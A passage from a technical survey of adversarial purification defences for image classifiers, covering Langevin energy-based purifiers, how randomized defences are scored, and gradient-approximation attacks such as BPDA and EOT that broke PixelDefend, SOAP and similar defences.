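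The quadratic example suggests why 100 steps are too few. Even at a curvature of 100, 61% of the perturbation remains by then. The example also suggests why the gains run out. By 2,000 steps, the perturbation is gone in the steep directions and shrinks so slowly in the flat ones that a few hundred more steps make little difference. Each additional step can also remove detail from the image or move it into another class. Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, because an image that the defended classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack.

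Running longer is not enough on its own. *Stochastic Security* tested the two older models that oversaturate images on perturbations computed against the classifier alone. Going from 10 steps to 1,500 raised accuracy from 37% to 38% for one and from 13% to 24% for the other, compared with a rise from 0.01% to 78.9% for the paper's own purifier. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) also calls long-run sampling the key to success, but notes that it typically takes more than 1,000 steps, which is a lot of computation even on modern hardware.

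The amount of erasure also depends on the step size τ. In a quadratic valley, it depends approximately on the number of steps multiplied by τ². The ImageNet purifier in *EBM Life Cycle* uses 200 steps with τ = 0.02, which by this measure equals 800 steps at the τ = 0.01 used for CIFAR-10. This helps explain how Hill and colleagues got some robustness from so few steps. The comparison is rough because the two energy functions may have different curvatures.

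*Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, by a separate group (Crum, Sunny and colleagues, 2023), tests how the quality of the energy function affects purification. The group wanted to know whether better sampling, perhaps one day on quantum computers, would make energy-based models more useful. They trained five models on CIFAR-10, using 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 Langevin steps per weight update, then used each one as a purifier with 1,500 steps and 150 runs per image.

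All five models restored most of the images that the researchers had attacked through the classifier alone. Models trained with more steps did better, both in this test and against an adaptive attack with approximate gradients, although the adaptive attack still reduced accuracy substantially. Natural accuracy also improved. This supports the metastability explanation, because a model that has had more sampling during training should keep images intact for longer. But training with more steps also took more computation, so the experiment does not show that Langevin steps are the best use of it.

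Crum and colleagues extended the trend line to estimate how many training steps would restore the classifier's original accuracy. The estimates were 655 steps per update for a budget of 7/255, 553 for 8/255 and 419 for 11/255. This decrease makes little sense if stronger attacks are harder to undo. The trend within the tested range is more believable than any projection beyond 200 steps.

### The argument from chaos

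Hill and colleagues offer a second explanation for their defence in *Stochastic Security*, based on chaos theory. A system is chaotic if a tiny difference between two starting points grows exponentially with time. The usual measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

λ = lim (1/t) log( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| )

where δ(0) is an extremely small initial difference, δ(t) is the difference at time t, and the limit is for large t. A positive λ means that differences grow exponentially, and a negative one means that they shrink.

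This looks like the reverse of the quadratic example, in which the original and attacked runs come together. Differences between runs grow only where the energy curves downwards in some directions, as it does at a saddle point. With a curvature of −100, each step multiplies a difference by 1.005, so 1,500 steps would multiply it by almost 1,800. A chain can pass through such places repeatedly while remaining in the same broad region. The original and attacked runs then end at quite different pictures, but both may still be pictures of cats. Chaos in this sense scrambles a perturbation instead of shrinking it, so preserving the class still depends on metastability.

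To look for chaos, Hill and colleagues multiplied the noise in each Langevin step by a factor η and estimated λ for many values of η. With weak noise, λ was zero, and it became positive a little below η = 1, the value the defence uses. Long sampling runs produced oversaturated images at low η, noisy images at high η, and realistic images only in a narrow window around 1. The defence therefore operates just inside the chaotic range, where the energy gradient and the noise are roughly balanced.

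Hill and colleagues conclude from this that chaos also hampers the attacker, who cannot obtain informative gradients through such a process. If the purifier magnifies every small PGD update into a large and unpredictable change, the gradient from one update is little help in predicting the effect of the next. They suggest looking for other chaotic transformations that could serve as defences.

The measurement does not establish this conclusion, because a positive exponent matters over 1,500 steps only if it is large enough. At 0.001 per step, a difference would grow about 4.5 times, which an attacker could easily tolerate. At 0.01 per step, it would grow more than three million times. An exponent just above the transition could be close to 0.001, close to 0.01, or smaller than both.

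The attacker also does not need to predict any single run, because the defended classifier averages its logits over many runs with different noise. This average can change smoothly with the image even when each run is erratic. Because of chaos, the attacker may need many runs to estimate how the average changes, since the gradients of individual runs can be huge and point in different directions. That would make the attack slower or noisier without making the classifier more robust.

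In the quadratic valley, differences along the direction of the gradient flow shrink, so λ is negative whatever the noise. This contradicts the theoretical claim by Hill and colleagues that λ must be at least zero for any Langevin process because such differences neither grow nor shrink. It does not invalidate the positive λ they measured at η = 1, but it means that zero is not the natural baseline they take it to be.

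The Leaky ReLU network complicates any link between chaos and gradients. Its energy gradient is constant within each small region, so if two runs stay in the same regions at every step, the difference between them never changes. The difference can grow only when the runs fall on opposite sides of a boundary, an effect that an exact derivative does not capture. Chaos and the lack of useful gradients are therefore largely separate in the original purifier. Du and colleagues tested the broader claim directly on their smooth version, where an attack using exact gradients through all 1,500 steps cut accuracy to about 6%.

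### The energy of attacked images

Purification is usually justified more simply, on the assumption that attacked images are improbable and therefore have high energy. Srinivasan and colleagues built their defence on this premise, and *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) still gives adversarial images as its example of a low-density region that training assigns high energy.

The evidence from the leading purifier is weak. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill and colleagues compared the energies of natural, attacked and noise images, and found that attacked images tended to have only "marginally higher energy" than natural ones. They took this as support for the premise. The difference is in the right direction, but it is so small that energy would be a poor way to detect attacks.

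A small energy difference between attacked and natural images can be compatible with good purification. Suppose that all 3,072 directions were quadratic valleys. The energies of natural images would then have a standard deviation of about 39. A full-budget perturbation that lay entirely in directions with a curvature of 25 would raise the energy by about 38, so many attacked images would have lower energy than many natural ones. Yet only 15% of that perturbation would survive 1,500 steps. Cleaning depends on how steeply the energy rises around the particular image, and comparing the energies of different images gives little information about that.

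Later measurements found attacks that lower the energy. They used a different energy function, one computed from the classifier's own logits:

E(x) = −log Σ exp( f(x)[y] )

where the sum runs over all classes y, and f(x)[y] is the logit for class y. Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found that untargeted attacks produced images with lower energy than natural ones, and that the energy fell further as the attack became stronger. By this measure, attacked images are more probable than real photographs. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, confirmed the result for untargeted attacks and observed the opposite for targeted ones.

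The cross-entropy loss explains both findings. For the correct class y, the loss equals −f(x)[y] − E(x). An untargeted attacker can raise this loss by lowering either the correct logit or E(x). For example, a picture with logits of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck" has an energy of −4.33. If an attack raises the "dog" logit to 4.5, the label changes and the energy falls to −4.98. If it instead lowers the "cat" logit to 2.5, the label also changes, but the energy rises to −3.50. A targeted attacker tries to reduce the loss for the chosen wrong class, which favours a higher E(x).

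The second route is effective even on its own. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) describes an attack that only raises the joint energy of the image and its correct label, which means lowering the correct logit. The attack reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. Whether attacks "raise the energy" therefore depends on which energy is meant and which attack is used.

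These results refute the general idea that an adversarial image must be improbable under any reasonable model, but they do not directly apply to a separate purifier. PGD changes the classifier's logits, so an energy calculated from those logits necessarily changes too. The purifier in *Stochastic Security* has its own network, which an attack on the classifier alone does not target. The only measured effect there is the marginal increase that Hill and colleagues reported.

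Beadini and Masi also show that attackers can control the energy. They first used the unusually low energy of attacked images to detect them, then designed an attack, High-Energy PGD, that fools the classifier while keeping the energy close to that of natural data. An attacker with the weights of a separate purifier could add its energy to the attack in the same way. If the attacker can find an image of a cat within the perturbation budget that already lies in a stable, low-energy region the classifier labels "dog", Langevin sampling will not tend to restore the "cat" label, and metastability would preserve the wrong label equally long.

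## Scoring a defence whose answers are random

The purifier in *Stochastic Security* adds fresh noise at each of its 1,500 Langevin steps, so its output for the same image differs from run to run. The classifier may label an attacked photograph of a cat "cat" after one run and "dog" after the next. Researchers computing robust accuracy have used different rules for whether such a photograph counts as correctly classified, and the choice of rule can change a published figure by tens of percentage points.

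### The averaged classifier

Hill and colleagues define the defended classifier as an average over every possible run of the purifier:

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

Here E is the average over the purifier's noise. The predicted label is the class with the largest average logit. F is deterministic even though T is random, because an average over all runs has a single value for each image. An attack succeeds if it finds an image within the budget that F labels wrongly.

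Nobody can compute this average exactly, so Hill and colleagues estimate it from H independent runs, or replicates:

F̂(x) = (1/H) · [ f(x̂₁) + f(x̂₂) + … + f(x̂_H) ]

Here x̂₁ to x̂_H are the H purified copies of the image. The estimate approaches F(x) as H grows.

An image needs more replicates when the decision is close. Hill and colleagues show two images that F labels correctly. In one, the correct class leads so clearly that a few replicates always give the right answer. In the other, the estimated logits of the top two classes overlap heavily, and a wrong label remains likely even with many replicates. They found many images whose label varied between estimates with about 10 replicates but was consistently correct with about 150. Earlier evaluations had typically used either a single run or the same 10 to 30 replicates as the attack, so some of the images they counted as broken may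 have failed by chance.

Majority voting is a simpler example of the same effect. Suppose each run labels an image correctly with a fixed probability and the majority decides the final label, with ties counted as errors.

| Number of votes | Image correct in 60% of runs | Image correct in 40% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 50 | 90% | 6% |
| 150 | 99% | under 1% |

Averaging over more runs makes an image that is usually classified correctly almost always right, and one that is usually misclassified almost always wrong. It can therefore raise or lower a defence's accuracy, depending on which kind of image is more common. Du and colleagues found both effects when they tested their smooth energy-based purifier on 510 CIFAR-10 images. Going from one run to 50 raised accuracy on unattacked images from 75.9% to 84.5%, and accuracy under an attack with approximate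 gradients from 44.1% to 49.8%. Under an attack with exact gradients, accuracy fell from 8.4% to 6.1%, because most of those images were already misclassified in most runs.

However, votes and average logits can disagree. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 3 higher than the logit for "dog" in four runs out of ten and 1 lower in the other six. A majority vote gives "dog", but the average margin is 0.6 in favour of "cat", so F gives "cat".

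### Stopping at the first failure

Using too few replicates is a worse problem when the evaluation checks many candidate images. PGD produces a new candidate at every update, and the attacker needs only one that works. Suppose an attack produces 50 candidates that F labels correctly, and each has a 2% chance of failing its check by luck. A checker who stops at the first failure will report a successful attack about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). Retesting the failed candidate once with fresh noise would cut this to about 1.3%.

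Hill and colleagues build such a second test into their evaluation:

1. Classify the unattacked image with 150 replicates. If the label is wrong, count the image as a failure and do not attack it.
2. At each of 50 PGD updates, purify the current candidate 15 times. Use these runs both to compute the attack gradient and to get a provisional label.
3. If the provisional label is wrong, purify the same candidate another 150 times. If the label is still wrong, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, continue.

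The two numbers differ because using 150 replicates at every update would take an enormous amount of computation, and the attack is already close to full strength with 15 to 20.

The second test removes most false successes but not all. If an image stays correct in 60% of runs throughout the attack and the checks use votes instead of logits, the 15-vote check is wrong 21% of the time, so at least one of 50 candidates will almost certainly fail it. The 150-vote confirmation lowers the chance of a false success to about 9%. Hill and colleagues ran the attack from five random starting points, which would raise that chance to about 36% if a success from any start counts. Few images are likely to stay this close to the boundary, but the error always makes the defence look weaker than F is. Hill and colleagues suspect that leftover randomness caused some of the failures they saw in attacks lasting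 several hundred updates.

### Saving an attacked image and checking it later

Du and colleagues separate the attack from the scoring. They save attacked images while the attack runs, then purify each saved image 50 times with new noise and average the logits. For the energy-based purifier, this check takes 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. Other researchers can recheck the saved images with more purifications per image without repeating the attack.

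To measure how much replicates matter, Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images. They used a diffusion purifier rather than an energy-based one; it adds noise to an image and then removes it with a trained denoising network. With one replicate, the defended classifier labelled 29, 34 and 35 attacked images correctly in the three trials. With 50 replicates, the counts were 33, 34 and 35, and the standard deviation of the accuracy fell from 5.4 percentage points to 1.7.

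Three trials are too few to measure the spread precisely, but the change is in the expected direction. Replicates also don't reduce the error from testing so few images. At an accuracy near 57%, a different random choice of 60 images would typically shift the result by about six points, compared with about two for the 510 images in the main experiments.

An evaluation that can stop at any of several hundred checks, like the one for which Hill and colleagues used 150 replicates, needs a very low error rate for each check. Fifty replicates can be enough when an evaluation scores a single saved image. It can tolerate a higher error rate because an unlucky result for one image will often offset a lucky result for another.

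The attack still has to choose which image to save. It can save the first candidate that the classifier gets wrong, the final candidate, or the one with the highest loss. The first misclassified candidate has barely crossed the decision boundary, if at all, and may well be classified correctly next time. In an example that Du and colleagues plot, the loss at the first misclassification was much lower than it became later, and it levelled off only after about 20 updates. They used the final candidate for ordinary PGD and the highest-loss one for a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Both attacks left the smooth energy-based purifier with 6.1% accuracy.

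The attack saves the image with the highest measured loss, but that loss is partly luck because it comes from random runs. Rechecking the image with fresh noise removes the luck from the score. However, a better image may have appeared earlier in the attack, in which case the defence looks stronger than it is.

Rechecking can change a published result considerably. One diffusion purifier had a reported robust accuracy of 46.9% under DiffAttack, an earlier attack on such purifiers. Du and colleagues reran the attack, saved the attacked images and measured 55.5% with one replicate and 61.6% with 50. Some of the difference may not come from the scoring, since accuracy on unattacked images also differed, at 87.5% in the original report and 93.3% in the recheck with 50 replicates.

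### Submitting the same image again

Scoring F makes sense if the operator also averages many runs before answering. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that diffusion purifiers are normally meant to purify an image once and classify the result. An attacker who fails can then send the same image again. A login system may block the account after ten tries, but a spam or phishing filter that keeps no record of earlier submissions allows any number of attempts.

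*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a run labels the image correctly with probability p, the chance of a correct label in all N submissions is pᴺ. At p = 0.6, the defence has a 0.6% chance of labelling all of ten submissions correctly. Even at p = 0.99, it has only a 37% chance over a hundred submissions. The attacker needs no further gradients and only has to see whether each attempt worked.

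Testing each image once cannot measure the risk that an attacker succeeds by resubmitting the same image. A defence that scores 50% on such a test may always get the same half of the images right, in which case resubmission changes nothing. Or it may get every image right half of the time, in which case only about 0.1% would survive ten submissions. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving M submissions requires at least M test runs per image. With fewer runs, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate overestimates that chance on average.

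They therefore purify each image ten times and report both the average accuracy over all runs and the share of images classified correctly in all ten. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, their attack left DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, with an average accuracy of 42.5%, and only 22.7% of images were classified correctly in all ten runs.

DiffPure also did much worse by the second measure on unattacked images, at 76.6% compared with 91.0%. Almost a quarter of these images got at least one wrong label in ten tries. A worst-of-ten score therefore mixes the damage done by a perturbation with the purifier's own unreliability, and should be reported with the score on unattacked images, although the cause of an error hardly matters to an operator who loses money whenever a wrong label gets through.

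Kassis and colleagues also object to the average over runs, because a few fragile images can dominate it. This criticism seems too harsh. The average is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets the correct label when the attacker submits it once, which is worth knowing, although it does not show how the failures are spread over the images.

One proposed improvement to the defence is to purify several copies of each image and take the majority label. In a test of one attack on DiffPure with ten purified copies of each image, accuracy was 17.2% if a single wrong copy counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.5% if the majority had to be wrong.

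Both figures probably include some false successes caused by stopping early. The attack ran for up to 100 updates, checked ten copies at each one and stopped as soon as it succeeded. Under the worst-of-ten rule, this gives it up to 1,000 chances. An image classified correctly in 99.9% of runs at every update would still fail 63% of the time. Even with majority voting, an image classified correctly in 80% of runs would fail about 47% of the time. An attacker who can submit a thousand pictures does have these chances, but "ten resubmissions" doesn't accurately describe that threat.

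Voting reduces the resubmission risk but doesn't remove it, because a vote over random runs is still random. Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes the majority label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and split the results into groups of various sizes, treating each group as one submission. Accuracy fell as the number of submissions grew, even with the 100 votes per prediction that the original defence used.

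For the image that is correct in 60% of runs, the scoring rules give very different answers:

| Scoring rule | What it measures | Chance of a correct score |
|---|---|---|
| One run | One submission to a system that purifies once | 60% |
| 150 votes | Whether the defence is right on average | 99% |
| Ten runs, all correct | Ten submissions to a system that purifies once | 0.6% |
| 50 votes, ten times, all correct | Ten submissions to a system that takes 50 votes | 36% |
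| 150 votes, ten times, all correct | Ten submissions to a system that takes 150 votes | 92% |

The averaged score is the right one for testing whether a model of natural images can undo a perturbation, because averaging keeps errors caused by the defence's randomness from counting as successes for the attack. It is of little use for judging the safety of a system that purifies each image only once. A published robust accuracy based on 150 replicates applies only to a system that also runs 150 replicates. At the speed Hill and colleagues reported, that would take about 20 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a consumer graphics card.

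### Using the same noise every time

Lucas and colleagues recommend resetting the random number generator before every prediction, which takes less computation. The same image then always gets the same label, so sending it again achieves nothing.

They argue that fixing the noise reduces robustness only slightly. An older energy-based defence, built from a classifier, did almost equally well with fixed and fresh noise. However, its only randomness was noise added at the start, so the result may not carry over to a purifier that adds noise at 1,500 steps. DiffPure's score fell more, from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%.

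Fixing the noise also lets an attacker tailor perturbations to it. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) computed perturbations against one noise pattern and then tested them with the same pattern. The robust accuracy of a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% when the noise changed between runs. Lucas and colleagues found a much smaller drop, but they attacked DiffPure with its own published code, which approximates the gradients, so their attack may have been too weak to exploit the fixed pattern fully.

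Yuezhang and Wei conclude that most of the apparent robustness comes from noise hiding the right direction of attack. They also criticise the usual way of testing, in which the attacker averages gradients over many runs but the evaluator scores the result on one new run, so the attack targets a different classifier from the one tested. In their measurements, perturbations made this way had a correlation of only 0.17 with those tailored to the noise used in the test. Accuracy under this kind of attack was 59.3%. The protocol that Hill and colleagues use avoids this mismatch because it both attacks and scores F.

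The 23.7% figure, though, assumes an attacker who knows the noise before choosing the perturbation, so it should not be called the genuine robustness. An operator can prevent this by drawing new random numbers after the image arrives, and under Kerckhoffs' principle those numbers can legitimately be kept secret. The figure does describe what could happen if an operator followed the advice to fix the noise and the pattern then leaked. Fresh noise avoids that danger but brings back the risk of resubmission, which the operator can reduce only by running more replicates or limiting the number of attempts.

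## Attacking through the purifier with approximate gradients

A defence's measured robustness depends on how strong the attack is. To attack the whole defence with PGD, an attacker needs the gradient of L(f(T(x)), y), the loss after purification. Plain PGD on the classifier uses the gradient of L(f(x), y), which leaves out the purifier T. It raises the loss at the incoming image, but the classifier receives T(x), which may contain little of the perturbation.

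For one run of the purifier, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∇ₓ L(f(T(x)), y) = Jᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), where z = T(x)

The second factor takes one backward pass through the classifier, evaluated at the purified image. The first factor, the Jacobian J, is harder to compute. It gives the rate at which each colour value of the purified image changes with each colour value of the incoming image, so for CIFAR-10 it has about 9.4 million entries. With the noise fixed, a single Langevin step has the Jacobian I − (τ²/2)H, where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the energy. The Jacobian of the whole purifier is the product of 1,500 such matrices, one for each step.

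A program can multiply a gradient by this product one step at a time, without writing out any matrix. But the usual method stores the intermediate results of all 1,500 network evaluations, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill and colleagues treated differentiating T as infeasible. Du and colleagues write that earlier evaluations often used approximations because of memory limits.

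The exact gradient might also be useless. In the quadratic valley, the derivative of the purifier along a direction equals the fraction of the perturbation that survives, which is 93% in a flat direction and almost nothing in a steep one. Where the energy curves downwards, the derivative can be far above 1. The gradient can therefore vanish in one direction and explode in another, and it changes with every draw of noise.

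### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe defences that stop gradient attacks only because the attacker cannot get a useful gradient. They call this problem obfuscated gradients and distinguish three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds its input. Stochastic gradients change from run to run. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of network evaluations. A Langevin purifier runs a long chain of random steps, so it risks the last two.

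Obfuscating the gradient leaves adversarial perturbations within the budget, and an attacker can find them by searching another way. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

The same paper lists five warning signs:

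- A single-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

Researchers still use such checks. Lin and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 128/255 on ten web pages, and accuracy with two diffusion purifiers fell to 30% and 35%. But passing the checks proves little. Athalye and colleagues warned that they might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises later researchers for treating them as a conclusive test of defences that add random noise.

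### BPDA: the real purifier forwards, a substitute backwards

Athalye and colleagues proposed a way around the missing Jacobian, called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real purifier when computing the loss, but pretends that it was some simpler function when computing the gradient. The commonest substitute is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged, whose Jacobian is I. The attack gradient is then

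∇_z L(f(z), y), where z = T(x)

The attacker purifies the image, computes what change to the purified image would raise the classifier's loss, and applies that change to the unpurified image.

A purifier that rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of four shows why this can work. A value of 121 becomes 120, and a tiny change to it doesn't affect the output, so the exact derivative is zero and gives the attacker no direction. But if the attacker raises the value by eight to 129, the output also rises by eight, to 128. For changes as large as the budget, the identity function describes this purifier much better than its exact derivative does.

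The forward pass has to use the real purifier. If the identity replaces the purifier in both the forward and backward passes, the attack becomes plain PGD on the classifier, which Athalye and colleagues found completely ineffective against PixelDefend. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more updates, but the errors matter less over many updates.

BPDA can also use other substitutes. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding changes in jumps, which Athalye and colleagues replaced with smooth ramps on the backward pass. With perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), BPDA reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%, whereas the designers' own attack had left it at 50%.

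### EOT: averaging the gradient over the noise

Attacking a purifier with random steps requires a second technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), because a perturbation computed from one run may depend on noise that won't recur. The attacker wants to fool the averaged classifier F, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can run the purifier several times at each PGD update and average the resulting gradients.

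Hill and colleagues combined the two techniques to attack their energy-based purifier:

Δ(x, y) = (1/H) · Σₕ ∇_{x̂ₕ} L( (1/H) · Σⱼ f(x̂ⱼ), y )

Both sums run over the H purified copies of the current attacked image x. One update goes as follows:

1. Purify x 15 times with fresh noise.
2. Classify the 15 copies, average their logits and compute the loss.
3. Find the gradient of this loss with respect to each purified copy, using the classifier alone.
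4. Average the 15 gradients, and move x by 2/255 per colour value according to the signs.

The attacker never differentiates through the energy network's Langevin steps, so memory is not an obstacle, but running time still is. Fifty updates require 750 purifications, or more than a million Langevin steps, for each copy of the attack on one image. Hill and colleagues needed about 2.5 days on four consumer graphics cards to evaluate the CIFAR-10 test set.

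### When the identity misleads

The argument for using the identity is that a purifier should barely change how an image looks, so T(x) ≈ x. However, two functions can have similar values and very different derivatives.

In a two-pixel image with the quadratic energy from before, brightening both pixels equally is a flat direction, with a curvature of 1. Brightening the first and darkening the second by the same amount, which makes a checkerboard, is a steep one, with a curvature of 400. Natural images contain almost no checkerboard, so apart from the noise, the purifier hardly changes them. If the classifier's loss rises three times as fast along the checkerboard as along brightness, its gradient at the purified image is, up to a common factor, 1 + 3 = 4 for the first pixel and 1 − 3 = −2 for the second.

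An attacker who treats the purifier as the identity when computing gradients follows the signs, brightening the first pixel and darkening the second. This produces a pure checkerboard perturbation, which the purifier erases. The exact gradient is 0.93 for both pixels because backpropagating through the purifier removes the checkerboard part. An attacker who follows this gradient brightens both pixels, and 93% of the perturbation survives. In a real image, the perturbation spreads over thousands of directions, so some of it will usually survive even when the attacker uses the identity. But the identity becomes a less accurate approximation as the purifier gets better at removing some changes while keeping others.

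*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measures how different purifiers change unattacked images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, and BPDA works well against them. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes, and BPDA is much less effective against them. An energy-based purifier with 1,500 noisy steps seems closer to the diffusion purifiers.

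Hill and colleagues had some reason to trust the BPDA approximation. The two older energy-based defences were tested by their designers with attacks that differentiated through the Langevin steps. Hill and colleagues found that plain PGD on the classifier was at least as strong as those attacks, and suggested that the complicated second derivatives might themselves obfuscate the gradient. But both older models oversaturate images, and a poor result from one set of exact attacks does not show that BPDA comes close to the best possible attack on a different model.

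Hill and colleagues argued that chaotic sampling denies the attacker informative gradients. If it does, this is a reason to distrust their measurement of the defence's robustness, because the main attack they used, BPDA, relies on gradients. Athalye and colleagues would say that such a defence has obfuscated gradients.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend was among the nine defences of 2018. It uses PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value from the values before it, row by row. The purifier follows the same order, replacing each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. Song and colleagues reported that this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under their strongest attack from 32% to 70%. Athalye and colleagues give the claimed accuracy as 46% for an ordinarily trained classifier at a budget of 0.031.

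Song and colleagues defined a white-box attacker as one who has the classifier's weights, and did not mention the purifier's weights. They dismissed attacking the whole defence, arguing that the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. BPDA avoids computing gradients through PixelDefend's PixelCNN by treating the purifier as the identity function on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy from 95% on unattacked images to 9% under attack. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

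Defense-GAN replaces the incoming image with a generated one instead of adjusting it. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) trained its generator G on unattacked images. To purify an image x, the defence uses gradient descent to find the input z that makes G(z) most like x, then classifies G(z). Samangouei and colleagues reported consistent protection against different attacks. In their white-box test, they differentiated through the search and put no limit on the perturbation, yet the attack fooled the strongest version of the defence less than 5% of the time. This suggested that the attack's gradient was broken, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image.

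Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because its designers had not shown that it worked on CIFAR-10. They first looked for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, since a perfect search for the output closest to such an image would return it unchanged. They found one every time, and the perturbations were on average only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

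These images did not fool the real defence, because its imperfect search moved them. BPDA did better but still left 55% accuracy, so Defense-GAN was the one defence that was only partly broken. Its remaining robustness came from errors in the search, not from the principle behind it. That is a weak basis for a defence, because a better search would make the defence easier to attack.

### MALADE and ME-Net

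MALADE, the class-aware Langevin defence, is closer to an energy-based purifier. In *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues, 2018), the sampling gradient comes from a network that learns to denoise images and preserve their labels. Srinivasan and colleagues argued that the sampling scatters images so widely that no white-box attacker could reliably cause a misclassification.

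The MNIST tests used much larger perturbation budgets than the CIFAR-10 tests. At 0.4 on the 0 to 1 scale, accuracy was 93.5% under PGD, 66.2% under BPDA and 62.2% under BPDA with EOT. Most of the drop came from the better gradient, and averaging over the noise lowered accuracy by only four more points. Randomness therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for the attacker, unless the averages used too few runs.

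Srinivasan and colleagues themselves reported MALADE's 0.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The undefended classifier scored 0%, so MALADE added almost no robustness. Later comparisons list the 0.48% beside PixelDefend's 9%, which wrongly suggests that someone else broke a working defense. With an adversarially trained classifier, MALADE raised accuracy from 32.9% to 33.9%.

The ME-Net defence drops a random selection of pixels, then rebuilds the image from a few simple row and column patterns. Its classifier trains on the rebuilt images. *ME-Net* (2019) reports better robustness than earlier methods under strong black-box and white-box attacks. The main white-box attack used BPDA with the identity and several random starts, but it did not use EOT to average the gradient over different selections of pixels.

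*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and measured 35% accuracy. Averaging over 40 random selections at each update reduced accuracy to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves without ME-Net, probably because the designers had trained this version against the weaker attack.

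Tramèr and colleagues then found that the identity was a poor substitute, because the rebuilt images looked almost the same as the ones with missing pixels. But the attack worked slightly worse when they differentiated exactly through the pixel-dropping step and used the identity only for the rebuilding. So a poor substitute can still produce a strong attack, and partly correcting it may not help. They also couldn't push the classifier's accuracy below 10% when they attacked it without the purifier. Training on damaged images had evidently made the classifier somewhat robust, so most of the remaining 15% accuracy probably owed little to purification.

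### SOAP and eight other defences

By 2022, many new defences ran an optimisation on each incoming image. One of them, SOAP, makes two altered copies of the image and adjusts the original until the classifier gives both copies similar outputs. *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021) explains that a perturbation that disrupts classification should also make these outputs differ, so making them similar again should restore the correct classification.

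SOAP's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.0% under a single-step attack on the classifier alone. That attack was often stronger than PGD in SOAP's original tests, which is the first warning sign on the 2018 list. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked SOAP using BPDA with a different substitute gradient. They averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, rather than using only the gradient at the final purified image, to push the whole purification path towards a wrong label. After 1,000 updates, accuracy was 3.7%.

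Croce and colleagues retested nine defences and found that every reported figure was too high. Seven of the defences purify the image. The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and the time they take to classify an image, relative to the classifier alone.

| How the defence changes the image | Relative time | Reported | Retested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes two altered copies agree (SOAP) | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
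| Adds noise and removes it in ten steps | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Makes it look unattacked to a detector, in one step | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Makes it look unattacked to a detector, in many steps | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores similarity between altered copies | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Raises the loss for all classes together | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the current label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

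Where the classifier was already robust, purification either had no effect on robustness or reduced it. The last defence could not have worked, because making a classifier more confident in its current label does not correct a wrong one. It only flattens the loss, which makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. The apparent gain of more than 12 points disappeared when Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label.

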